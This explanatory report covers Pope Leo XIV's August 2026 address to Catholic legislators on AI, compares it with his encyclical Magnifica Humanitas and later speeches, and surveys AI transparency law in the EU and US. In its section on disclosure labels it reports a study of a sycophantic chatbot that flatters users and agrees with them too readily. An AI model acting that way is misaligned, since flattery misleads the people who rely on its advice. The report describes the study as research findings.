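# Pope Leo XIV's requests to Catholic lawmakers on artificial intelligence, August 2026

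## What is the International Catholic Legislators Network, and why did the pope address it on AI?

Pope Leo XIV, who became head of the Catholic Church in May 2025, has made artificial intelligence (AI) one of the main subjects of his teaching. On Friday 21 August 2026, he spoke about it at the Vatican to members of the International Catholic Legislators Network (ICLN), an association of Christian politicians. He asked for laws that require transparency, protect families, and safeguard rights and democratic institutions while encouraging innovation. The Vatican published the speech under the title *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026). It is roughly 800 words long in English and draws heavily on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the far longer letter on AI that Leo released in May 2026.

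### A network of Christian politicians

Cardinal Christoph Schönborn, then archbishop of Vienna, and David Alton, a member of Britain's House of Lords, founded the ICLN in 2010 to promote Christian values in politics, according to *Katholische Parlamentarier tagten in Mariazell* on the Austrian church website katholisch.at. Schönborn is still a patron, alongside Cardinal Charles Maung Bo of Myanmar. As Arocho Esteves (2026) reported in *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers*, the network promises Christians in public office "faith formation, expert education and a global network of peers and friends" on its website. That description doesn't mention drafting bills or agreeing on a common platform.

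The network's main event is a conference lasting several days each August, usually in or near Rome. During the Covid pandemic, members reduced it to a pilgrimage to Mariazell, an Austrian shrine. The network also teaches online. Catholic News Agency, in *Online course for Catholic politicians to study Thomas More, John Paul II*, described a course on the virtues of statesmen that also presented Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish secretary-general of the United Nations, as a model.

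The fullest account of the ICLN's structure is a 2024 article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, *PM Orban Addresses Christian Conference*. It describes the network as a non-profit limited liability company under Austrian law, with a permanent staff and headquarters in Vienna, a legally and financially separate partner office in Washington, and representative offices in Nairobi and Singapore. According to the article, the network is funded by participation fees and "carefully screened private donations" and has no institutional or governmental connections. The article gives no source for this, no sums and no donors' names. The donors' identities would be worth knowing when a conference is about regulating a very rich industry.

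The claim of no institutional connection also needs some qualification. It may well be true of the network's ownership and money, but two cardinals are its patrons, and popes receive its members in audience. At least some invitations also pass through Church bodies. Five Nebraska state senators went to the 2025 conference after the Nebraska Catholic Conference, which represents the state's bishops in public affairs, passed on the invitation. Catholic Voice's *State senators bring a unique perspective to the Capitol* reports that they used their own funding, which fits the Hungarian paper's statement about fees.

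The conference also draws state legislators with little role in world politics, such as the Nebraskans, some of whom brought their families. One of them, Rita Sanders, was attending for the second time. Although the network's founders and teaching are Catholic, some attendees are not, including Ben Hansen, another of the Nebraskans. Viktor Orbán, who as prime minister was the best-known speaker at the 2024 conference, belongs to Hungary's Reformed Church.

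Orbán, then Europe's most prominent nationalist head of government, is at one end of the network's political range. He spoke at a conference on war and constant crisis in Frascati, outside Rome. A year later Tom Suozzi, a Democrat who represents part of New York in the US House of Representatives, joined the group for its audience with Leo and praised the pope's call for "authentic human flourishing", as Long Island Press reported in *Rep. Tom Suozzi meets with Pope Leo XIV at Vatican*. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, had told an earlier gathering that laws should build bridges between political perspectives, according to Catholic Online.

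The network is non-partisan in the sense that politicians from opposing parties attend, but two famous attendees from different years are too few to show how evenly the parties are represented. There is a little evidence that it leans conservative on family questions. Alice Muchiri, who coordinates the ICLN's Africa chapter, is listed in the *Committee of Experts* of the Political Network for Values, an international group that campaigns for "Human Life, Marriage, Family and Religious and Conscience Freedom". One official's affiliation with another group doesn't establish the politics of the whole association, but it suggests that Leo's words on marriage and the family would be well received there, perhaps better than his words on regulating companies.

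### The August 2026 meeting

The network met in Rome from 20 to 23 August 2026. It was the seventeenth annual meeting, according to the Holy See Press Office's notice of the papal audience, *Udienza ai partecipanti al XVII Incontro Annuale* (2026). The theme was "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control". The pope addressed the participants on the second day in the Clementine Hall, a reception room in the Apostolic Palace.

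This kind of audience leaves little room for discussion. Sanders recalled that at the 2025 audience Leo spoke to the group, blessed them and then greeted people one by one. Her colleague Tony Sorrentino put the talk at twenty minutes. The pope does not take amendments or answer questions about a particular bill, which partly explains why the 2026 speech is worded generally and contains no draft clauses.

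The pope's address to the network on AI was partly routine. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the Meeting* (2024) records that Francis received the network in 2021 and 2024, and Leo received it in his first summer as pope. On these occasions a pope usually speaks about the theme his visitors bring. In 2025 the theme was major-power politics and "Corporate Dominions", according to the text that the Vatican (2025) published, and AI is closely related to corporate power.

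Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name chiefly with Leo XIII in mind, the pope who responded to the industrial revolution, because AI now posed a comparable challenge to human dignity, justice and labour. His encyclical on AI, published less than three months before the August 2026 address, called for legal frameworks, independent oversight and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility". Legislators can provide the first two, and at the ICLN meeting he could address legislators from several continents who had already come to Rome to talk about AI.

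### *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is Leo's first encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, and its subject is the protection of the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on capital and labour, and spoke in person at its launch in the Vatican's New Synod Hall ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date places the letter in the tradition of Catholic social doctrine, the Church's body of teaching on economic and political life, which historians usually trace to *Rerum Novarum*. The text has five chapters and 245 numbered points (LaPresse, 2026). Its central image is the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of a people who build a tower to heaven for their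 own glory. Leo holds that humanity can use AI to build another such tower or to serve every person's development. In his August address, he cited the encyclical by paragraph number in six places.

### What authority does a papal speech have?

Catholics are not required to respond to every papal statement in the same way. Popes very rarely define a doctrine infallibly, and neither the encyclical nor the address does so. The pope's ordinary teaching ranks below such definitions, and canon law, the Church's internal legal code, requires Catholics to give it a "religious submission of the intellect and will". That is a serious disposition to accept the teaching, though less than the assent of faith. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, said Catholics can judge how firmly a pope means something by the character of the document, how often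 he repeats the point, and how he speaks.

An encyclical is a type of document that ranks well above an address. A pope prepares it at length and directs it to the whole Church, and often to everyone of good will, while an address is for the visitors in front of him. The August address carries more authority than its form suggests because much of it restates a recent encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the sentences Leo carried over keep the authority they had there. A request that appears only in the address is papal advice to a visiting group. A Catholic should take it seriously but can more easily disagree with it.

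A second limit concerns subject matter. The same council warned lay people not to expect their pastors to have a concrete solution to every complicated problem, and added that no one may claim the Church's authority exclusively for his own opinion where faithful Catholics reasonably differ. How to write an AI statute is such a problem. Leo can teach that people have a right to privacy, but whether a regulator should license AI models before release, or a court should award damages afterwards, is a judgement about means. Two Catholic legislators could therefore quote the same address and vote on opposite sides.

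Neither text binds ICLN members in civil law. The pope makes civil law only for Vatican City. Elsewhere, legislators answer to constitutions and to voters, many of whom are not Catholic, and Leo attached no Church penalty to ignoring his requests. He has to rely on persuasion, and its effects are hard to trace. Sorrentino said he came away from the 2025 conference with a duty to educate children in the faith, and in the same interview he described his successful effort to let Nebraska families spend education savings on school tuition. He plainly connects the two, but his comments do not show that the trip to Rome changed a law. The effects of the 2026 address will be hard to trace for the same reason.

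### The five principles

Leo gave the legislators five principles of Catholic social doctrine and called them "the sure criteria for discernment", meaning the tests for deciding whether a use of technology is good. He did not define the principles, presumably because this audience would know them. The AI policy examples below are illustrations that did not come from him.

- The inviolable dignity of every person is the foundation of the other four. In Catholic teaching human beings have their worth from God, who made them in his image, so no one can earn it, forfeit it or lose it by being unproductive. A law in this spirit is the European Union's ban on social scoring, the practice of grading people by their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated matters.

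- The common good is the set of social conditions that allow all people and groups to flourish. It differs from a sum of private gains, in which a large profit for a few could outweigh a loss for everyone else. A council deciding whether to permit an AI data centre would have to count the neighbours' water and electricity bills as well as the tax revenue.

- By the universal destination of goods, Catholics mean that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone. Private property is legitimate, but owners hold it with obligations to people who have none; John Paul II called this a "social mortgage". One application would be a public computing centre where universities and small hospitals could run AI systems without having to rent capacity from a large company.

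- Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, with higher levels helping where needed. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, when he had overmighty states in view. Under it a school could decide whether to allow chatbots in class, while a national agency tested the chatbots for safety, which no school has the means to do.

- Solidarity is a settled commitment to the good of others, on the ground that all are responsible for all. John Paul II distinguished it sharply from a vague feeling of compassion. Rich countries would practise it by sharing the results of their AI safety tests with countries that cannot afford to run any.

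These principles rule out some practices. A government that scored its citizens by algorithm, or a company that treated its workers purely as inputs to a system, would violate the first. On most live questions of AI law, the principles are less decisive because they can conflict. In the American dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws, a Catholic could argue from subsidiarity that states should keep their own rules because they are closer to the people affected. Another could reply that a model released in California reaches every state on the same day, that no state can supervise it well alone, and that the common good therefore requires a single national standard. The second argument also appeals to subsidiarity, but emphasizes the words "able to make them well". Leo told the legislators that oversight can work at local, national and international levels, but he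 did not say which tasks belong to which.

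## What exactly did the pope ask lawmakers to do, and how much of it was new?

Leo said "I encourage you" in only one sentence of the August address, which was about family policy and did not mention AI. He phrased most of his other wishes as things that legislation "should" do, or as conditions that "are required" for doing them. Readers have to infer the rest from his complaints about how people use technology now. A legislator who wants to claim the pope's support for a particular bill therefore needs to check how he worded the relevant passage.

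### The moral question and the Tower of Babel

Leo XIV opened by asking what people ought to do with technology, as well as what they can do. Soon after, he said that technology should be judged by whether it helps people to become "more fraternal and responsible". Three months earlier, in paragraph 85 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he had also required innovations to respect "our common home and future generations". The address doesn't mention the environment, although Leo had complained in the encyclical about the energy and water that AI systems consume. He also gave the legislators only five of the six principles in paragraph 96 of the encyclical, omitting social justice, which appears only in a quotation later in the speech.

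The choice Leo gave the lawmakers, between a new Tower of Babel and technology that serves everyone, comes from paragraphs 7 to 10 of the encyclical. In Genesis, the builders fear being scattered across the earth and want to secure their power, but they lose the ability to understand one another and scatter anyway. Leo described their project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". He used "Babel syndrome" to mean idolizing profit at the expense of the weak, erasing differences, and pretending that one language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into data and performance.

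The encyclical pairs Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court. Nehemiah asks the king's permission, inspects the ruins in silence, gives each family a section of wall to repair, and deals with the opposition. Leo stressed that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above", and a few paragraphs later included legislators among the people who have their own section to build.

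The August address unfortunately leaves out Nehemiah, whose work of winning approval, surveying damage and coordinating people who disagree is roughly a legislator's job. The story of Babel alone gives lawmakers something to avoid but little idea of how to proceed. It is also an awkward guide to the scale of regulation, because a legislator could use a story about a single language and a single direction against a world AI authority as easily as against a monopoly.

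The pair of images explains how Leo could warn of Babel and still tell his visitors not to hinder innovation. In paragraph 9 he wrote that the main choice is not "between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology", since technology takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it, and on that view regulators are among the builders. According to InfoVaticana's *Artificial intelligence, ecology and global leadership* (2026), Leo had already contrasted Babel with the New Jerusalem in June, in a message to a gathering at Borgo Laudato Si', the Vatican's ecological centre at Castel Gandolfo.

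### What legislation should do

Two sentences contain the core of the speech. In them Leo gave six aims for sound legislation:

- encourage scientific and technological creativity;
- safeguard fundamental rights and freedoms;
- protect users against exploitation;
- preserve people's privacy;
- make the use of "emerging technologies" transparent;
- guarantee that those technologies "strengthen democratic institutions".

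Leo said that the legislators' task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He then said that laws should encourage creativity "while safeguarding" rights, which makes protecting rights grammatically secondary to encouraging creativity. An opponent of heavy regulation could fairly quote both phrases if they also quoted the next sentence, which lists four protective duties and does not mention innovation again.

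Some of the address's wording is loose. Leo spoke of protecting "users", but the people whom an AI system affects most are often not its users. When a bank scores a loan application, the bank is the user and the applicant may never see the software. Leo had covered applicants in paragraph 164 of the encyclical, which says that decisions about credit, hiring and access to services must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". The address need not be read as withdrawing that requirement, but a legislator who worked from the address alone could miss it.

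The request for transparency is similarly inexact. "Emerging technologies" includes gene editing and brain implants as well as AI, while "use" is rather narrow. A hospital that told patients when software had read their scans would be transparent about its use, even if the developer published nothing about how it had trained or tested the software. Leo had been more exact in the encyclical, where he asked for rules to make the way platforms select content more transparent.

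The most demanding of the six aims is that AI strengthen democratic institutions. AI would have to make parliaments, courts or elections work better than before, perhaps by helping citizens follow a long bill or a court clear its backlog. A ban on fake videos of candidates would only keep an election from getting worse. No statute can guarantee that AI will improve an institution, but "guarantee" is probably just a speechwriter's variation on "ensure". The Vatican's Italian version, *Ai Partecipanti al Meeting dell'International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026), swaps the two verbs, using *garantire* for transparency and *assicurare* for institutions. Both versions plainly ask for strengthening, so that part of the request is deliberate.

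### The means

Leo quoted the four means listed in paragraph 106 of the encyclical: "robust" legal frameworks, oversight by independent bodies, "informed users", and a politics that does not abdicate its responsibility. The last is more a warning to the lawmakers he was addressing than a policy.

The Italian text of this sentence differs from the English in two places. Where the English has "robust", the Italian has *adeguati*, which means adequate or suitable, and a law can be suitable without being strict. Where the English has "informed users", the Italian has *educazione degli utenti*, the education of users. An English-speaking legislator might draft a labelling rule, under which a company could claim to have informed users who clicked past a notice. An Italian legislator would think of schools, which need teachers and funding. The rest of the encyclical supports the Italian sense. Leo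 wrote in paragraph 140 that education about AI includes teaching people when they ought not to use it, and in paragraph 170 he recommended "education in digital sobriety".

Leo added that oversight should allow open discussion of the ethical frameworks behind AI systems and keep any "single ideology or interest" from dictating their values. The call for open discussion comes from paragraph 107 of the encyclical, where he argued against the idea that alignment, the developers' term for making an AI system act on human values, is enough. He objected that somebody has to choose the values, and that a more moral AI is insufficient "if that morality is determined by a few".

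In the encyclical, "the few" are the people who control AI, currently mostly companies. The address broadens the complaint by using the word "ideology". It would apply equally to a government ministry or a company that prescribed a chatbot's political opinions, and American conservatives who think chatbots lean left could also read it as support for their view. Leo did not say how an overseer would recognise a dominant ideology, or who would take part in the open discussion.

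### The warnings

Leo warned that AI could make poorer nations more reliant on wealthier ones, and that innovation might then become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He said a "subtle form of domination" already exists, in which algorithms determine who is visible, platforms shape public debate without accountability, and optimizing systems comes before the dignity of workers.

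Leo proposed no remedy with either warning. He asked only for vigilance about dependence, and he included himself in the "we" who must be vigilant. A legislator in Kenya might respond by putting public money into local computing, and one in California by regulating what American firms do with foreign data, but Leo expressed no preference between such measures in the address.

For the paragraph's second problem, he cited paragraphs 95, 150 and 171 of the encyclical, which go into more detail than the address. In 95 he blamed private control of platforms, data and computing power, which tends to "evade public oversight" when a few firms hold it. In 150 he described workers who lose skills, come under automated surveillance and have to keep up with machines. In 171 he called for "clear rules, transparency, the possibility of recourse" and proportionate limits on intrusive technologies to address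 social control through data. Of these four remedies, the address names only transparency.

### Marriage, parents and young people

Leo used his firmest language about the family. He said laws "should" do the six things above, but AI "must never be allowed to erode" the family, which he called the primary cell of society. He said AI could do this by turning people and their relationships into "data and simulations", by exposing the young to a mass of content that "distorts desire", and through economic models that leave families financially insecure.

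Immediately after this, Leo encouraged lawmakers to pursue policies that strengthen marriage and families, support parents as educators, and let young people face the future with confidence. He left the choice of measures open. Read alone, the request could justify a housing subsidy or longer parental leave, neither of which has anything to do with AI. But he introduced it with "for this reason", which ties it to the three dangers, so a law on chatbots for children would answer it at least as well.

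The teaching is old. Leo called the family "the first school of humanity", and the Second Vatican Council used almost the same expression in 1965. But the address gives families unusual prominence. The encyclical discusses them under education and employment, several chapters into a long text, while the 800-word address devotes a paragraph to them, including its only first-person request. This emphasis suited an audience that probably already cared about family policy.

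### What Leo left out

Leo named no bill, company, regulator or country. He proposed no ban, no technical threshold above which a rule would apply, and no deadline for passing such a rule. He also said nothing about weapons, although the encyclical has a passage on military AI and many of his visitors vote on defence budgets.

The occasion partly explains why the requests were not more specific. Leo's visitors work in different legal systems, and a clause that fitted one parliament would be useless in another. In the encyclical, he had recalled Paul VI's view that it is unrealistic to expect the Church's social teaching to provide one answer for every context. But without specifics, nobody can check in two years whether a legislature has done as the pope asked, and a politician can praise the address without committing to any vote. In the encyclical, Leo's sentence about legal frameworks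 begins with "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", a clause he did not read to the legislators.

### What earlier popes' visitors had already heard

Leo credited the line about innovation to Francis, who had addressed the same network on 27 August 2021, but he borrowed more than that line. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2021), Francis called "the administration of technology for the common good" one of the greatest challenges of the age, and Leo repeated those words without quotation marks. Francis also told the legislators that regulation "has nothing to do with curbing technological advances" and that prudent laws can guide technology. Leo closely paraphrased this when he described the lawmakers' task.

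Francis never mentioned AI in that speech, but in some respects he was more specific than Leo. He gave four examples of what laws should prevent: child pornography, the misuse of personal data, attacks on infrastructure such as hospitals, and false information on social media. He also justified legislating by saying that innovations left "to market forces alone" can threaten human dignity. Leo said nothing as direct about markets in his address.

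Two years later, the network met under the theme of corporate capture and technocracy, and Francis warned its members about the reduction of human relationships "to mere algorithms". In *Greeting of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2023), he was talking about social media, where a false sense of belonging can leave young people isolated. Leo's phrase about data and simulations expresses the same worry, but "simulations" also covers chatbots that imitate a friend, not just software that ranks a friend's posts. Francis recommended a "culture of authentic encounter" in response and did not ask for any law, whereas Leo asked for policies.

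Leo first spoke to lawmakers about AI on 21 June 2025, when he received parliamentary delegations from 68 countries. AI was the last of his three subjects, after economic inequality and religious freedom. As *Audience with Members of Parliament* (2025) records, he said that AI would be a great help to society if it did not undermine human dignity and fundamental freedoms, and that it should neither diminish nor replace people. He compared the "static memory" of machines with the creative memory of humans. He said that politics could not ignore the challenge, but did not say what politicians should do about it. All six aims of August 2026 are more specific than anything in that speech.

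Two months after that audience, Leo met the ICLN for the first time as pope and did not name AI. *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2025) was about Augustine's *City of God*, which contrasts a city built on self-love and pride with one built on the love of God. Leo mentioned technology only in passing, when he spoke of the "unprecedented influence of global corporations and technologies" and when he doubted that "technological convenience" was enough for an ideal future. The 2026 speech still has a similar structure, with two ways of building a society, one of them proud, and Christian politicians in a position to choose. Leo made the connection himself in paragraph 130 of the encyclical, where he moved from Augustine's two cities to Babel and Jerusalem. He also used similar language about conscience in both speeches, hoping in 2025 for a world "where power is tamed by conscience" and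 calling a year later for "political authority guided by conscience".

The network had already heard the general case for regulating technology in 2021 and the moral framework in 2025, but this was the first time a pope had given it a list of legislative aims for AI.

### How much came from the encyclical

The American Catholic writer Christopher Hale thought the speech restated the encyclical, and he was largely right about governance. The English text quotes only 32 words directly from the encyclical, but those words cover laws, oversight and ethical frameworks, and they include most of the speech's advice on how to achieve its aims. Journalists had noticed the main quoted sentence long before August. The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* quoted it within about a day of the encyclical's release.

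Leo reused the sentence about legal frameworks from his May encyclical for a different purpose. There, it is part of an argument for caution and follows a defence of going more slowly. In the August address, it explains how to reach six aims, the first of which is to encourage creativity, so it sounds friendlier to industry.

He also left out most of the encyclical's firmer requests, including several in the very paragraphs he cited.

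| Subject | In *Magnifica Humanitas* | In the August address |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A slower adoption of AI "at times" (106), and politics able to slow things down (107) | No mention of slowing down |
| Automated decisions | People can understand and contest decisions on credit, jobs and services (164) | Transparency in use, with no right to contest |
| Children online | Age limits, accountable service providers, protection against sexual exploitation (142) | Support for parents, and a warning about harmful content |
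| Work | Verifiable measures on employment, retraining and participation whenever AI comes in (156) | A warning about workers' dignity |
| Data | Regulated ownership, with data managed as a shared good (108) | Personal privacy |

The row on children is the most surprising. In paragraph 142 of the encyclical, Leo wrote that "interventions by legislators are appropriate" and listed them. Three months later, he spoke to legislators about young minds but did not mention the list. He gave no explanation. He may have assumed that they had read it, or he may have wanted to avoid taking sides in countries where age limits were in dispute. Legislators can still cite paragraph 142, but as part of the encyclical rather than as something Leo asked for on 21 August.

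A few elements of the address appear to be new. Leo asked for laws guaranteeing that technology would strengthen institutions. The encyclical's passages on AI governance and on truth and democracy did not ask for this, and were concerned with protecting democratic life from manipulation and concentrated power. He also called for oversight at the local, national and international levels, whereas he had earlier asked for oversight with public participation without specifying levels. The reference to a single "ideology" is new in its wording, though the idea is not entirely new. These additions make the address more useful to a politician than a set of extracts would have been, but they carry less doctrinal weight than the rest of it.

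### The UNESCO speech and the October meeting

Leo returned to the subject twice in the following ten weeks, before different audiences. On 25 September 2026 he visited the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, and told diplomats, academics and young delegates that people were casting human dignity aside for efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*). His argument was more philosophical than in August. In *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, Stanciuc (2026) summarized him as saying that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means.

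Two themes carried over: domination and the protection of the young. AI must serve humans and not become "an instrument of domination and injustice", according to the headline of Euronews's *AI must serve humans* (2026). Leo became more direct about the young. He asked the international community to protect children and young people from AI and other new digital technologies, according to *XIV. Leó pápa a fiatalok megóvását szorgalmazta a mesterséges intelligenciával szemben* (2026), a report on Vajdaság MA, a Hungarian-language news site in Serbia. In August he had asked national politicians to support parents, but in Paris he put the duty to protect on states acting together. The headlines did not mention transparency or independent oversight, which were prominent in the address to legislators.

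The larger change came on 30 October, when Leo spoke to AI researchers at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute for bioethics. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who attended, published the first of Leo's five considerations in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). In it, Leo repeated his August point that people must ask what purpose the technology should serve, not only what it can do. But he now said that they have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications", whereas he had told the legislators only to guide innovation. A government that took "reject" seriously would need the power to prohibit some applications.

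He was also more specific about law, warning against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued in its own name. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) took its headline from his remark that machines are instruments and not persons. According to AFP's Japanese report, *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), he also said that the people who develop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. If an agent were a legal person, its developer could try to shift the blame to it.

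Leo also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic Culture reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He had already warned the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, an association for the study of public administration, against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. However, he had not mentioned the use of force to the ICLN.

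Leo's emphasis on oversight shifted toward international institutions. In August, he had listed the local, national and international levels together. By October, he was describing the "most urgent" challenge as identifying international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Catholic Culture reports that he considered many of the principles already known but the institutions to apply them missing. A national legislator can help create such an institution by ratifying a treaty, but cannot do it alone.

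A parliament could write several of the October points into law with little interpretation: AI systems have no legal personality, developers answer for the conduct of their agents, and a human being decides on the use of force. Nothing in the August address is as easy to turn into law, although the legislators, unlike the scientists, had the power to pass such provisions.

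## What would a law on transparency about AI have to require?

Leo XIV used the word "transparency" once in his August address and did not define it, so the address gives legislators little help in acting on his request. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is more useful because it explains what he fears will happen without transparency. Paragraphs 102 to 111 treat responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI together. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* quotes Leo's objection to letting an algorithm select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". Alberto Giubilini, an ethicist at the institute, doubts that AI threatens people's ability to decide, but he shares part of Leo's worry because he thinks people who delegate a task to AI may falsely feel less responsible for the result.

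On this view, the purpose of transparency is to let people find out who is accountable for a decision. Leo goes further in paragraph 164, asking that people be able to understand and contest such decisions. A notice saying "this service uses AI" does not identify who is accountable or enable people to understand and contest a decision.

Lawmakers use "transparency" for at least five duties, and a bill can impose any one of them without the others.

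| Duty | Who tells whom | A law in force | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that AI is in use | The maker of a system tells the people who talk to it | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Labelling AI-made content | The maker marks it for machines; the publisher labels some of it for the audience | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) and (4) | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 | The same |
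| Explaining decisions | The organisation that decides tells the person affected | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Explaining rankings | An online platform tells its users | EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | 17 February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Disclosing safety information | The developer tells the public and the state | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |

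Suppose a nurse in Lyon applies for a car loan on her bank's website. A chatbot answers her questions and collects her payslips, a scoring model predicts that she will not repay, and a language model writes the refusal letter. What she would learn about these systems depends on which transparency duty applies, and under some duties she would learn nothing.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

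The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the amended text of the Act's main transparency rule. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies or public bodies that put systems on the market under their own names, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. Providers can leave out the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems that the police use are also exempt.

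The European Commission wants companies to read the "obvious" exception narrowly. Its guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also limits the duty to systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange with a person. It does not cover systems that work only in the background.

The nurse's bank therefore has to use a chatbot that identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her about the scoring model, which never interacts with her but has much more influence on whether she gets the car. Another part of the Act will require lenders and employers to notify people when a "high-risk" system helps to decide their case. That part was also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Net Influencer's *The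 EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* lists credit among the postponed uses. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Those reasons may be good, but for sixteen months the Act requires disclosure of the bank's chatbot and not of its scoring model.

A chatbot can persuade people just as much when they have seen a notice that it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and some of them saw such a notice together with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the notice and by 13.1 points with it. An equivalence test planned in advance ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The common objection that people ignore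 such notices does not explain this result, since 97.8% of the participants who had seen the label remembered it afterwards.

One possible reason is that many people had already guessed they were talking to a machine, so they learned nothing new from the label. A notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce its influence. Article 50 requires a different disclosure, but a legislature could require this one of any company that builds a chatbot to sell something or win votes.

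More specific wording doesn't always help much, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three notices on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A plain statement that it was AI changed none of the participants' perceptions. Warnings about sycophancy lowered their moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and made them slightly less willing to use it again. But the warnings had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

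These results weaken the argument that identity notices protect people against manipulation, but not the simpler argument that people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a human being, which is probably closer to Leo's concern with dignity. The nurse might also respond to a notice by asking for a member of staff, which no attitude scale measures.

### Labelling what AI has made

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, must disclose deepfakes. These are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because the European Commission says the audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure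 without special tools.

The rule for text is much narrower. Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they are exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. This exception fits the encyclical's emphasis, since it excuses a publisher from labelling only when someone is answerable for the content. The Act places no duty on private individuals who make deepfakes for non-professional purposes, which leaves out much of what circulates on social media.

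Labelling is nearly irrelevant to the nurse. The company that supplied the letter-writing software may have to mark the text so that machines can detect it as AI-generated, but the bank doesn't have to tell her that AI wrote the letter, because a private letter doesn't inform the public.

Political advertising is a more important case, and recent campaigns in the United States show the effect of patchy rules. By 11 October 2026, ahead of the midterm elections, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on such ads in 2024. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The total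 spent reached $187 million after the election, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

In the best-known example, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, ran an ad showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. An EU campaign that ran such an ad would have to disclose the deepfake. If the ad were evidently satirical, the campaign could do so in a way that did not interfere with the satire.

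*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) draws on ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and having staff look for telltale visuals. Searching for disclaimers finds every ad that has one, but an undisclosed ad with convincing footage can escape notice, so the true share without disclosure is probably higher than 70%. But the sample may exaggerate how deceptive the typical AI ad is, because journalists write about shocking deepfakes more than about mundane uses such as a synthetic handshake.

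An undisclosed AI-generated ad is not necessarily illegal. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that no federal law requires a disclaimer and only 30 states have some requirement. The ads ran in 34 states, and many of them may have broken no rule. That is an argument for having a rule, but it also means that the number of undisclosed ads can't show how well the existing state laws work. A stricter law would meet little public resistance. In a survey that Greenwood also reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said.

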